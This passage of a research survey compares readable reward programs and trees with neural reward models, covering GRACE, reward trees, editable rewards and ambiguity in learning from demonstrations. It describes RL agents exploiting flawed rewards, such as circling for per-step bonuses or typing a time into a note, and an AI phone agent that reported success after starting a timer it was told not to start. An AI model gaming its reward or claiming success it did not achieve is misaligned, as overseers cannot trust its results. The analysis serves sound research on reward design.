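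The prior knowledge of the two models differed as well. GPT-4o has read a great deal of code, quite possibly including code for MiniGrid, and it knows what "go to the red ball" usually means. The vision-language model behind GAIL also had some pretraining, but it is far smaller. (GAIL itself dates from 2016, and newer neural reward models learn from large collections of robot videos before they see the task.)

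These differences were smaller on the simulated robots, where the state is a list of numbers that a network can use as easily as a program can, and the features had no names that would let the language model use its knowledge of walking. The advantage of programs also largely disappeared. This suggests that their advantage on BabyAI came mostly from the symbolic input and the language model's prior knowledge, though the robots also differ from the mazes in other ways.

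In the robot experiments, a trained agent also supplied GRACE with new negative examples over ten rounds, so GRACE's results there do not come from demonstrations alone. GAIL and AIRL receive new data from the learner throughout training, so this did not give GRACE an unfair advantage.

Two further experiments on BabyAI would help separate these explanations. The first is to train a small network on the symbolic grid, with the same eight demonstrations and eight random trajectories. The second is to search for programs without a pretrained language model. If the small network did nearly as well as GRACE, the input would explain most of the difference. Sapora and colleagues report that GAIL failed on most levels with eight demonstrations, but they again used the version that learned from images.

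### Demonstrations, practice and model calls

GRACE is more efficient than GAIL in its use of demonstrations, but not in training steps or language model calls. It used eight demonstrations per BabyAI level, while GAIL used 2,000. Every agent trained for 10 million steps. GRACE also made about 2,000 language model calls per robot, and its published settings allow about as many for a BabyAI level. GAIL does not need a language model.

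Whether this is a good trade depends on how expensive demonstrations are to collect. On BabyAI, a bot produces them automatically, so 2,000 of them cost almost nothing and the language model calls may well cost more. If a person had to steer a robot for a minute per demonstration, the 1,992 extra demonstrations would take about 33 hours, and most people would rather pay for the model calls.

The ten rounds of agent training add to the amount of practice the robots need, and Sapora and colleagues don't say how much they used. This may not matter in a simulator. With a physical robot, practice could easily take more time and effort than collecting demonstrations. In that case, a method that saved demonstrations but needed ten more training runs would not be worthwhile.

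### Reward trees and networks with the same data

Before GRACE, researchers had compared readable rewards with neural ones in experiments that kept more conditions equal. Their readable rewards were reward trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the state to reach a leaf containing the reward. The key-and-door program from the first section is a reward tree with two tests and three leaves.

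The trees in these studies learn from preferences instead of demonstrations. A person watches recordings of two attempts and says which is better, and the learned reward should give the better one a higher total. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) introduced the method and tested it in four small environments, with 600 to 620 preferences each, or about an hour of a person's time. With simulated preferences, agents trained on the trees did as well as agents trained on the true reward in two environments and slightly worse in the other two. With preferences from 62 human participants, the method worked in two of the four. The main experiments did not include a neural reward model.

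*Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) added that comparison on three simulated flying tasks. In Follow, an aircraft has to join another in formation; in Chase, it has to keep a turning aircraft in view at the right distance; and in Land, it has to approach a runway. Both kinds of reward model learned from 1,000 preferences over 200 attempts, supplied by a program with access to the true reward. The neural reward model was a network with three layers of 256 units. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023), a follow-up from the same group, reports that they tried to vary only the form of the reward model.

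They measured how much worse an agent does with the learned reward than with the true one:

regret ratio = (return with true reward − return with learned reward) / (return with true reward − return of a random policy)

A ratio of 0 means that the learned reward works as well as the true one, and 1 means that it is no better than acting at random. The table shows medians over ten runs. The older tree method chooses the next question to group steps from attempts of similar estimated quality, while the newer one chooses it to directly reduce the number of preferences that the tree predicts incorrectly.

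| Task | Network | Tree, newer method | Tree, older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

The network did best on all three tasks, and on Chase it did slightly better than the true reward. The newer trees had about 20 leaves and scored 4 to 12 percentage points lower than the network. The behaviour they produced was often hard to tell apart from that of agents trained with the network. On Chase, for example, the agent with the best tree dropped below the minimum safe altitude in only 8 of 500 attempts.

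The gap was largest on Follow, where the true reward is a simple weighted sum of features. A tree gives the same reward to every state in a leaf, so it can only approximate a smooth slope in steps. The true rewards for Chase and Land contain thresholds, which suit a tree better. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the gap may close as the true reward becomes less linear, but three tasks are too few to establish this.

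On Follow and Land, the newer trees predicted the preferences more accurately than the network, but the network produced better agents. This is further evidence that a reward model that ranks examples more accurately does not necessarily train a better policy.

Bewley and colleagues also reduced the amount of data. With a quarter of the preferences, neither kind of reward got much worse, and both tolerated about 20% wrong answers. The gap between tree and network tended to shrink with scarcer or less reliable data, although the network usually stayed ahead. A readable format may therefore help a little when data are scarce, but the effect here is far smaller than the difference between 8 and 2,000 demonstrations. The trees had no language model to suggest sensible questions, which again suggests that prior knowledge is important to GRACE's success. The 2023 follow-up repeats these regret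 figures, so it is not an independent replication.

### Trees trained by gradient descent

Ordinary decision trees are poorly suited to images because a test on one pixel is seldom useful. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (Kalra and Brown, 2023) uses trees in which each test is a small neural network that outputs the probability of going left or right, so gradient descent can train the whole tree. After training, the predicted reward can be either the average over all leaves, weighted by their probabilities, or the reward of the most likely leaf. Using a single leaf is easier to explain because each reward then follows from a few definite choices.

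Kalra and Brown compared these trees with neural reward models trained on the same preferences. In CartPole, a cart has to balance a pole for up to 200 steps while staying on a track. In the digit grids, every cell contains an image of a handwritten digit whose value is the true reward. Breakout and Beam Rider are Atari games. For CartPole and the Atari games, the table gives the average of the middle half of the runs, which limits the influence of unusually good or bad ones. For the Atari games, the tree's results come from the better of two training methods.

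| Task | Tree, all leaves | Tree, likeliest leaf | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, usual start (maximum 200) | 200.0 | 200.0 | 179.5 |
| CartPole, start at the edge of the track | 8.3 | 7.9 | 8.8 |
| Digits 0–3 (% of the best possible return) | 98.1 | 95.3 | 99.5 |
| Digits 0–9 (% of the best possible return) | 97.3 | 92.9 | 97.7 |
| Breakout (score) | 29.3 | 16.6 | 48.9 |
| Beam Rider (score) | 94.9 | 64.1 | 254.9 |

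The trees did at least as well as the network on CartPole and nearly as well on the digit grids. When the cart started at the edge of the track, which the training data did not cover, every learned reward failed, including the readable trees. The true reward still gave 185.3 in that test.

On the Atari games, the network was clearly better. The tree had a higher mean score on Breakout, 83.5 to 58.3, but only because a few runs scored very high. Using only the most likely leaf, instead of averaging over the leaves, lowered the score in three of the four comparisons on these games. Kalra and Brown suspect that the reward from a single leaf is too sparse for an agent to learn from, whereas averaging gives it smaller differences to follow. If so, averaging helps the agent learn but makes the reward harder to explain. Larger trees are also harder to explain. The tree for digits 0–9 needed four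 levels of questions, and although agents trained with it did well, Kalra and Brown found it hard to work out how it sorted the digits.

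## What a readable reward allows

Agents trained with reward networks usually performed slightly better than agents trained with reward trees learned from the same data. The case for readable rewards therefore depends partly on what people can do with them, such as finding and correcting errors, checking properties and reusing parts. The longest program that Sapora and colleagues print, which rewards an agent for setting a timer on an Android phone, is a good test of how much of this is possible.

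### How the timer program works

The program receives the user's request and a structured text description of the current screen. It searches the request for a number followed by "hour", "minute" or "second", and the screen for a time. It then compares the two as strings of digits. A request for 16 minutes and 35 seconds becomes "1635", which is also what a person would type on the app's keypad.

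The program gives 0.2 if the Timer tab is open and up to 0.7 more for digits that match from the left. If all the digits match, it returns 100. For an agent typing the four digits one by one, the rewards are:

| Time on the screen | Digits | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 00h 00m 00s | 0 | 0.2 |
| 00h 00m 01s | 1 | 0.375 |
| 00h 00m 16s | 16 | 0.55 |
| 00h 01m 63s | 163 | 0.725 |
| 00h 16m 35s | 1635 | 100 |

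This is sensible shaping, since every correct keystroke raises the reward. The prompt contained only a general instruction to include intermediate rewards, and the language model generated the digit comparison itself.

### Finding errors by reading

The reward program counts matching digits as success whether or not the timer is running, according to a comment above the line that returns 100. AndroidWorld's definition of the task is stricter. The instruction, recorded in H Company's *Android World Task*, a log of an AI agent attempting the task, asks for a timer of 16 minutes and 35 seconds and adds "Do not start the timer." The reward program has a function, `_is_timer_running`, that looks for a Pause button, but the program never calls it.

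The distinction mattered when H Company's agent entered the digits and the timer started by itself. The agent paused it, reset it to 16:35 and reported success. In later attempts it searched the app's settings for a way to turn off the automatic start, didn't find one, and reported failure.

The reward program handles some of these cases correctly by accident. A running timer soon shows different digits, so one that has counted down to 16:24 earns only 0.55. But a timer that the agent has started, paused and reset earns 100, although the instruction was not to start it. This may be because the demonstrations show people carrying out requests such as setting a timer for 6 hours from now, which presumably requires starting the timer.

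One could check a neural reward model for the same fault by giving it two screens that differ only in whether the timer is running. If it returned the same reward for both, the fault would be just as clear. However, somebody would have to think of that test first, whereas someone reading the program can notice the question from its comment. Bewley and colleagues mention other ways to study a reward function after training, including measuring how much each input matters and simplifying the function. These can indicate where to look, but they do not necessarily produce a rule as explicit as "matching digits earn 100".

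Reading the part of the program that interprets requests turns up more errors:

| Request | Timer that earns 100 |
|---|---|
| 6 hours from now | 6 hours |
| 1 hour 30 min | 1 hour |
| 1.5 hours | 5 hours |
| five minutes | 1 minute |

The program checks for the abbreviation "min" only if it has found no hours, minutes or seconds, so it ignores the 30 minutes in the second request. In the third, it looks for a whole number directly before "hour" and finds the 5. The fourth contains no digits, so the program defaults to one minute. The held-out recordings probably did not include such requests, because the program made no mistakes on them. An agent trained on such requests would learn to set the wrong timer.

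### Correcting the program

To make the program follow AndroidWorld's instruction, one could have it remember whether the timer has run at any point in the attempt:

```python
# in __init__
self.was_started = False

# at the top of reward_fn
self.was_started = self.was_started or _is_timer_running(state)

# in _reward_timer, where all digits match
return 0.9 if self.was_started else 100.0
```

This edit takes three lines of code and no new demonstrations, though agents already trained on the old reward would have to train again. Someone who prefers not to edit code can add a recording of the unwanted behaviour to the negative examples and have the language model revise the program. Sapora and colleagues describe this as an easy way to fix misunderstandings.

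But the edit above introduces a new error. The function `_is_timer_running` returns true if the screen shows any button labelled "Pause". At one point, H Company's agent had two timers on the screen, a running one of ten hours and a paused one of 16:35. On such a screen, the edited program would withhold the reward for a correct new timer because the other timer has a Pause button.

To correct a neural reward model, one would collect screens with running timers, label them as bad and continue training. This doesn't require understanding any code, but the same weights determine the rewards for other screens, so those may change too. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn of catastrophic forgetting, in which updating a network makes it lose something it learned earlier. They propose learning a reward from expert data before training any agent,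 so that people can inspect it, correct it and use it for several agents. They argue that when a method learns the reward and the policy together, much of the work on the reward is lost with each new model, and they call this loss "Alignment Waste".

GRACE already works roughly this way on BabyAI and the phone tasks, where the search for a reward finishes before any agent trains on it. Malomgré and Simoens do not require the reward to be a program, and one option they discuss is the nearest-neighbour method, which scores a state by its similarity to stored examples. Adding or removing examples to correct it affects only similar states, but such methods often struggle with complicated inputs. Deep networks handle those inputs better, but corrections to them are less likely to stay local. A program is easier to read than either, but edits to it are not always local. For example, changing the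 function that interprets requests could affect every timer the agent sets.

The paper also suggests a simpler way to correct a network, by passing its score through a separate, adjustable function. This could make the reward more or less sensitive to high scores without changing any weights, but it could not distinguish a running timer from a stopped one if the network gave both the same score. The paper appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas and illustrates the proposal with a toy world, so it is better evidence of what people want from an editable reward than of what works.

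### Testing and proving properties

Malomgré and Simoens want every correction to pass two automatic checks before an expert approves it. The first looks for new faults caused by the correction. The second, a regression test, checks that the reward still gives the right answers on a library of known cases. For the timer program, the screen with two timers would be a useful addition to that library.

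These checks need only inputs and outputs, so they work equally well for neural reward models. But with a program, a person can read the code to decide what to test. For example, someone who sees the branch for requests without digits might try "five minutes", and someone who sees the branch for "min" might try it together with "hour".

Some properties of a program can be proved for all inputs. If the digits do not all match, the timer program returns at most 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9 per step. Sapora and colleagues limited attempts to 20 steps, so an agent that never matches all the digits collects at most 18, while one that matches them on the last step collects at least 100. The agent therefore cannot gain by stalling, unlike in the earlier example with two doors. If attempts lasted 200 steps and ended on success, stalling could earn up to 180, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

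Zhou and Li go further with the constraints on their sketches, which push learning towards programs that have the desired properties.

The proof does not establish that a match means the agent has set the timer. The program looks for a time on the screen in four ways, and only the last checks that the Timer tab is open. If an agent typed "16 minutes 35 seconds" into a note, the program would return 100.

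A similar proof for a neural reward model would be harder. A simple cap of 0.9 on the network's output would also apply to finished timers. Proving that only a full match earns more than 0.9 would require defining a full match precisely in terms of the network's input, which is difficult when the input is a screenshot.

Reward trees are easier to check because each leaf gives one fixed reward. Bewley and colleagues examined their best tree for Chase, the task of following a turning aircraft. The true reward has a large penalty for flying below an altitude of 50, and the 17-leaf tree had learned this threshold exactly. It had not learned the ideal distance of 20 from the other aircraft. A reader can see this because the smallest distance in any of the tree's tests is 43.3, so no distance test separates 20 from 40.

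Even the altitude rule seems to have gaps. One leaf contains some states with very low true reward, and Bewley and colleagues suggest that a better tree would split this leaf further, perhaps by altitude. If they are right, the tree penalises low flight on some branches but not on another. A reader could check for this by searching the 17 leaves for any with a high reward and no lower limit on altitude.

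### Tracing a reward to its data

A reader may also want to know why a reward has a particular value. In a reward tree, this has an exact answer. The method first estimates a total reward for each recorded attempt from the preferences, then divides it evenly among the steps of the attempt. The reward of a leaf is the average over all the recorded steps that fall into it. Suppose that a leaf contains four steps from an attempt worth −20 and one step from an attempt worth −10, and that both attempts lasted 20 steps. Its reward is then

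(4 × −1 + 1 × −0.5) / 5 = −0.9

Bewley and colleagues used this rule to explain an odd leaf in the Chase tree. The leaf gave a high reward to a state in which the other aircraft was more than 73 units away. It contained a single step, from the eighth-best attempt in the data. That attempt was good overall, so every step in it received a share of the credit, including this bad one.

They also traced the low reward for flying below the altitude limit. The leaf that assigns this reward contained 30 steps from four attempts. The data included 49 comparisons between an attempt that entered this leaf and one that visited the neighbouring leaf above the limit, and the attempt that stayed above the limit was preferred in all 49. This strongly supports the rule, though the comparisons are not fully independent because they involve only four low-flying attempts.

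People can also use the tree to explain the score of a whole flight. In one attempt, the reward rose over the first 16 steps as the aircraft closed the distance, then dropped sharply when it went below the altitude limit. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* suggests giving such explanations to trainee pilots, and learning a separate tree for each expert so that people can compare the trees to find biases or disagreements. No pilots took part in the experiments, so both ideas remain proposals.

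GRACE has no comparable formula that connects a line of code with particular demonstrations. It does prompt the language model to explain each correction, although the explanation may not be the real reason for the change. Anyone who saves the prompts and the successive versions of the code can find out when a line first appeared and which mistakes were in the prompt that produced it. Some methods estimate how much each training example influenced a neural reward model's output, but the estimates are approximate and do not produce a rule.

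### Reusing parts

A function written to reward one task may be useful for another. Sapora and colleagues studied this on BabyAI, using a single program to reward many different tasks. For each generation of the search, they counted how many new modules the language model wrote and how many existing ones it reused.

New modules were common at first but became much rarer after generation 10, when the search shifted towards reusing existing high-level modules. The model rarely used `Goal`, a module that summarises a set of goals, until it reorganised the code at generation 30, after which it used `Goal` heavily. It also reused `agent_pos` at least five times after introducing it.

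Sapora and colleagues prompt the model to reuse code, although they describe the reuse as emerging naturally. Their first prompt includes an instruction to design for modularity, and their mutation prompt includes one to reuse existing utilities where possible. The counts also don't show whether reuse saves anything. A better test would be to give the finished library to a new search on unfamiliar tasks and measure whether the search needs fewer demonstrations or model calls. Reuse also spreads mistakes, since a wrong object code in a shared table affects every task that relies on it.

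There is some evidence that human goals suit this kind of reuse. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, asked people to invent games for a simulated bedroom full of toys, and translated the 98 games into programs by hand. If we ignore which objects the games used, the five most common structures made up 47.5% of all occurrences, but half of the 126 structures appeared only once. A library would therefore cover many common elements, such as throwing a ball into a bin, but would often lack something people want.

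Neural reward models can share parts too. A network trained on one task is often a good starting point for another, and a single network can serve several tasks. But a network's parts rarely have clear boundaries, so it is hard to extract the part that recognises open doors, for example, and reuse it in another reward model.

### How well people understand reward programs

Each line of the timer program has a definite meaning, but the program's length makes it hard to check. Much of the difficulty comes from regular expressions, which are compact patterns for searching text. To decide whether the Timer tab is open, the program searches for the label "Timer" followed, on the same line, by a field that marks an element as selected. This works if every element of the screen has its own line. If the whole description is a single line, the pattern can match the label of an unselected Timer tab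 and the "selected" field of a later element, and the agent gets a reward of 0.2 for the wrong tab. A reader can't tell from the program alone which format the phone produces.

Another pattern ignores hours when the screen spells out the time in words, so a timer of 1 hour 5 minutes 20 seconds would count as one of 5 minutes 20 seconds. Again, the code doesn't show whether the app ever displays times in that form. A careful reader can list such risks but needs real screens to find out which ones matter.

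A language model wrote the comments in these programs, and they help only if they are right. A BabyAI program printed by Sapora and colleagues has a table that converts the agent's direction into a step on the grid, with comments that label the four directions south, east, north and west. The Farama Foundation's MiniGrid source code has the same four steps in the same order, but labels them right, down, left and up. The BabyAI program's code is probably correct and its comments wrong, so a reader who changed the code to fit the comments would probably break it.

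In the Hopper program, a penalty on two features has a comment describing it as a bonus. A later line penalizes the same features again, with a comment that this avoids rewarding them too much. The second penalty compounds the first mistake, and both lines look reasonable to anyone who reads only the comments.

Neither Sapora and colleagues nor Bewley and colleagues tested whether other people could understand their rewards. Bewley and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Sanneman and Shah that compared techniques for explaining rewards by human-oriented measures. Davidson and colleagues did collect ratings, but of games rather than rewards learned from demonstrations. They obtained 892 sets of ratings from 100 people, who rated the games on seven qualities, including how easy they were to understand. People had created some of the games, and a model that searched for new game programs had generated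 the others. The model's games that resembled human examples were about as easy to understand as the human ones, but those unlike any human example were harder. This suggests that people can find a goal hard to understand even when it is a valid program.

To test directly whether readable rewards are easier to verify, researchers could give people a learned reward program with a known error and measure how often they find it. A second group could look for the same error in a neural reward model by trying out inputs. Without such a comparison, the evidence comes mostly from researchers analysing their own examples.

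Even a reader who understands a reward completely may not be able to predict what an agent will learn from it. How the Hopper robot ends up moving, for example, also depends on its body, the simulator's physics and what it happens to try during training. In the timer program, typing the time into a note earns the same reward as setting the timer. An agent that already knows how to use the clock app would probably set the timer, while one that starts by pressing buttons at random might discover the note first. A reader can see from the program that both are possible, but would have to train the agent to find out which one it learns.

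## What demonstrations leave undecided

A person can understand every line of a reward program and still not know whether it rewards the right thing, because several different rewards usually fit the same demonstrations. Sapora and colleagues describe two BabyAI tasks on which GRACE made such mistakes. On OpenTwoDoors, it often generated a reward that ignored the order of the doors. On SortColors, where two balls have to swap rooms, it sometimes generated a reward that checked whether the agent had picked up and dropped both balls, but not where it had dropped them.

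### Two rewards for the same two doors

Suppose that the agent has to open the red door and then the blue one. `AnyOrder` below ignores the order, while `RedFirst` remembers which door opened first:

```python
RED, BLUE = 0, 2

def is_open(state, colour):
    door = (state[:, :, 0] == 4) & (state[:, :, 1] == colour)
    return (door & (state[:, :, 2] == 0)).any()

class AnyOrder:
    def reward_fn(self, state):
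        return float(is_open(state, RED) and is_open(state, BLUE))

class RedFirst:
    def __init__(self):
        self.first = None
    def reward_fn(self, state):
        red, blue = is_open(state, RED), is_open(state, BLUE)
        if self.first is None and (red or blue):
            self.first = "red" if red else "blue"
        return float(red and blue and self.first == "red")
```

The training data might consist of eight demonstrations and eight 100-step attempts by a random agent that never gets both doors open. The programs return the same reward for every state in these recordings. They differ only on a new attempt in which the agent opens the blue door at step 10, opens the red door at step 20 and then stands still until step 100:

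| Recorded states | AnyOrder | RedFirst |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, before the blue door opens | 0 | 0 |
| Demonstrations, last state | 1 | 1 |
| Random agent | 0 | 0 |
| New attempt, after both doors are open | 1 | 0 |

With GRACE's fitness formula and a policy probability of 0.25, both programs score −1.70 on the original data. Adding the new attempt to the negative examples lowers `AnyOrder` to −1.78 and leaves `RedFirst` unchanged. If the recording stopped as soon as the red door opened, it would contain only one misjudged state among 820, and the difference between the scores would shrink to about 0.001, which is barely enough to rank the programs correctly.

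Without the new attempt, a preference for short programs leads to the wrong one. `RedFirst` is about 46 tokens longer, so the description-length bound, with its 64-token alphabet, requires about 1,900 more examples for an error of 10%. GRACE's fitness does not penalize length, but a language model may well write the simpler program first, and if it does, no recorded mistake will prompt it to add the memory.

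More than one program can still fit the data after one negative trajectory is added. A third program could give a reward when both doors are open and the agent is facing the blue one. This condition holds at the end of every demonstration, because the agent has just opened the blue door. It never holds in the negative trajectory, so that trajectory cannot distinguish this program from `RedFirst`. An agent trained on the third program could earn the reward by opening the doors in the wrong order and then walking back to face the blue door.

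The expert's path to the final state gives a clue about the order. An efficient expert who didn't care about the order would start with the nearer door. If each door is equally likely to be nearer, such an expert would open the red door first in all eight mazes only once in 256 times. The classical IRL objective can use this clue if later rewards count for less, because the expert's detours then look like mistakes under `AnyOrder`. GRACE's fitness on BabyAI can't use it, because its only expert states are the final ones.

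In SortColors, the correct program may be the simpler one. It only has to check that the red ball is in the right-hand room and the blue ball is in the left-hand one, whereas a program that checks for picking up and dropping has to remember what the agent did. Shortness therefore can't explain the mistake of checking for picking up and dropping. Both programs fit the demonstrations, and an attempt in which the agent drops each ball where it found it would distinguish them. Since no agent learned SortColors with any reward, it isn't known how much harm the faulty program would have done.

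### The cost of treating the learner as wrong

Somebody has to notice that the order is in doubt before they can add a suitable negative trajectory by hand. Sapora and colleagues also suggest treating all the learner's states as negative, which doesn't depend on anyone noticing. An agent trained on `AnyOrder` will tend to start with the nearer door, which is the blue one in about half the mazes, so it produces the missing examples by itself.

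But as in the key-and-door task, the learner's successes also become negative examples, this time in the other half of the mazes. The table shows how this affects fitness, using the same policy probability as before. For simplicity, the only negative states are the last states of the learner's attempts, which all end with both doors open.

| Program | Half the attempts in the right order | All attempts in the right order |
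|---|---|---|
| AnyOrder | −2.56 | −2.56 |
| RedFirst | −2.13 | −2.56 |
| Returns 0 for every state | −1.83 | −1.83 |
| Returns 1 only for the eight recorded final states | −1.70 | −1.70 |

With the learner's attempts as negative examples, `RedFirst` at first scores higher than `AnyOrder`, as intended. Once the learner always succeeds, the two programs score the same again, and a lookup table of the demonstrations scores higher than both. Real data would also include many ordinary failures, which would weaken this effect but not remove it. One could leave successful attempts out of the negative examples, but then a person or a benchmark has to provide the success labels. Sapora and colleagues used no learner data on BabyAI, so their experiments there do not test this repair.

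### When the expert may be irrational

The clue from the expert's detours works only if the expert is efficient. Somebody who wants both doors open in any order, but habitually starts with red doors, would produce the same eight demonstrations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, where the planner is a function that turns any reward into a policy. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and many pairs give the same result. For an expert who opens the red door and then the blue one, they include:

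| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Maximises total reward | 1 for opening red, then blue |
| Minimises total reward | −1 for opening red, then blue |
| Opens red, then blue, whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Maximises the reward of the next action only | 1 for whatever action the expert takes |

Any reward fits any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. More observation does not help, since the proof holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. The choice of reward still matters, because a competent new agent given the reward in the second row would avoid opening the doors in that order.

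The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity K of an object by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and argue in three steps that this remedy fails:

1. Any pair that fits also gives the policy, by running the planner on the reward. So K(π) is at most K(p, R) plus a small constant.
2. Given the policy, a few lines of code build the pair in the third row or the one in the fourth. The complexity of these degenerate pairs is therefore at most K(π) plus a small constant.
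3. Together, these steps mean that no pair that fits, including the true one, can be much simpler than the degenerate pairs.

The reversed pair in the second row adds little more than two minus signs to the true pair, so it is about as simple. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify exactly how a person's behaviour departs from their goals. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They support the conjecture with qualitative arguments but do not prove it.

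An assumption about the planner avoids the problem. If the expert is fully rational, only the first row of the table remains plausible. Zhou and Li's formula for the probability of a trajectory expresses a weaker assumption, noisy rationality, which allows for random slips but not systematic ones. If a person starts with the red door out of habit, every further demonstration strengthens the wrong conclusion that the order matters. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because behaviour alone can't establish them.

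One objection is that the argument would also count against using simplicity in physics, where any pair of laws and initial conditions could be replaced with a "law" that lists everything that happens. Scientists nevertheless use simplicity successfully. But two theories that predict the same events are equally useful for prediction, whereas two rewards that predict the same behaviour can lead a new agent to do opposite things. Another objection is that if goals and planning really produce human behaviour, the true pair of reward and planner may be its shortest description. This would undermine the conjecture, but the reversed pair would still be about as short.

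A more promising reply is to look at how a person decides as well as what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who calls in a poker game against Bob. She might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above one half, because she wants the money. Or she might estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below one half, because she wants him to win. These two algorithms lead to the same action but reveal different goals, provided that their variables mean what their names suggest. The hard part is working out what the "variables" in a human brain mean.

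Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring preferences. People often agree about what others want, so they must share some assumptions, and a small set of these might be enough.

The theorem matters little for the benchmarks in this literature. The BabyAI demonstrations come from a bot that solves each level optimally, so the planner is known. GRACE also makes the simpler assumption that the demonstrations end in success, which is enough to rule out the reversed reward. The problem becomes serious when people make consistent mistakes in pursuing a goal and nobody has marked which attempts succeeded.

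### Which trajectories identify a reward machine

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, determine exactly how much behaviour is enough to learn a reward machine when the expert's planner is known. Their expert maximises reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour, so it takes each possible action some of the time. The learner knows which event each state stands for, such as being in room A, but not the rewards or the stages of the task.

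One task is to patrol four rooms in the order A, B, C, D. An expert in a given cell heads for B if it has just visited A, and for C if it has visited both A and B. If two histories lead to different behaviour in the same cell, the machine must be in a different stage after each. The method passes such pairs of histories as constraints to a logic solver, which finds the smallest machine that satisfies them all. It then fits the rewards by ordinary IRL.

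Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of length |S| · u² are enough, where |S| is the number of states and u is an upper limit on the number of stages. In the proof, the true machine and a candidate run side by side. There are at most |S| · u² combinations of a state and the two machines' stages, so a longer history must repeat one. Cutting out the loop leaves a shorter history that ends in the same combination. For the patrol task, with 16 cells and four stages, the limit is 256 steps, but histories of six steps were enough in practice.

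Even then, the method can only narrow the reward down to the set of machines that produce the same behaviour in that environment. In another task, a robot has to stack blocks in configuration a and then b without passing through a forbidden configuration d. Success earns 1 on every later step. Passing through d earns 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. After either outcome, the robot can no longer affect its reward, so it acts at random, and an observer can't tell from its later actions whether it succeeded. The true machine has four stages, and more than 1,000 four-stage machines fit this behaviour. The smallest that fits has three, so preferring the simplest machine again gives the wrong structure.

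These results assume that the learner knows the expert's exact action probabilities after every history up to the required length. Shehab and colleagues leave finite sets of demonstrations to future work, so the theorem does not establish whether eight demonstrations are enough.

In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) drop the assumption that the learner knows which events matter, and the same limit on length holds. They also let the learner choose what to ask. It looks for two histories that end in the same cell and that half of the remaining candidate machines put in the same stage, then asks how the expert would act after each. If the answers differ, the learner can discard every candidate that put both histories in the same stage. If the answers are the same, it can discard nothing, because an expert may act the same way in two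 different stages.

On the patrol task, histories of length 6 left 1,152 candidates. With up to 250 questions for each further step of length, the method had narrowed these by length 13 to the 36 relabelled copies of the true machine in 96.6% of trials. Randomly chosen questions still left 378 candidates on average. The equivalent in the two-door task would be to find an attempt that GRACE's best programs score differently and ask a person whether it counts as a success. `AnyOrder` and `RedFirst` score any attempt that starts with the blue door and ends with both open differently, so one answer would be enough to choose between them.

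### Training on a slightly wrong reward

Training can turn even a small error in a reward into bad behaviour. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, using rewards that the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote from task descriptions. The errors came from the model's interpretation of the task rather than from ambiguous demonstrations, but an agent can exploit either kind.

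For the 8×8 Door Key task, one of the programs added 0.02 to the reward for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in only about 5% of attempts. A hundred steps forward add 2.0, twice the benchmark's maximum reward for success. Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding. In the other common failure, programs misrepresented the environment, for example by using the wrong number for an action.

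They contrast such bonuses with potential-based shaping, which provably leaves the best policy unchanged. It gives every state s a potential Φ(s), and a move from s to s′ earns an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose that holding the key has a potential of 0.1, everything else has 0, and γ is 0.99. Picking up the key earns 0.099 and dropping it on the next step costs 0.1. After discounting, the cost is also 0.099, so repeating the two actions gains nothing. The generated programs did not have this form and came with no such guarantee.

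The table shows the percentage of successful attempts, averaged over ten runs. "Refined" means the model revised its program up to three times after short training runs, with warnings about common failures.

| Task | No added reward | First draft | Refined | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door Key 8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
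| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

On LavaGap and FourRooms, the agents did better without added reward. On Door Key, success depended almost entirely on which program the model wrote. Training ten agents on one program gave success rates with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, compared with 47.5 for ten different programs.

Better prompts and models reduced these failures. With a full description of the environment, all the programs used valid actions and fields, and first drafts by Claude Opus 5 led to 91.1% success on Door Key and 84.2% on KeyCorridor. Refinement raised both figures to 99.9%, but after correcting for multiple tests, Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant benefit from refinement in any of six such comparisons.

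They flagged exploitation when the average reward was high but the success rate was below 20%. Like GRACE's shaping step, this check needs a separate measure of success. On simulated running tasks, which have no defined success, a false warning appeared in every round and led the model to remove useful parts of the reward.

### Ambiguity in neural reward models

A neural reward model trained on the same 16 recordings of the two doors would have the same ambiguity. If it received one state at a time, it could not represent which door had opened first, though it might learn to reward facing the blue door. If it received whole trajectories, it could learn the order, but it could also fit the recordings without learning it. More layers or longer training would not help, because the recordings would still lack an example that resolves the ambiguity.

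The difference, as with the timer program, is that a reader can see the gap in the code. `AnyOrder` stores nothing about the past, so it cannot depend on the order. This helps only if the reader knows that the order matters. Someone who had seen only the demonstrations might approve `AnyOrder` as a clear and correct description of the task.

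## When the environment changes

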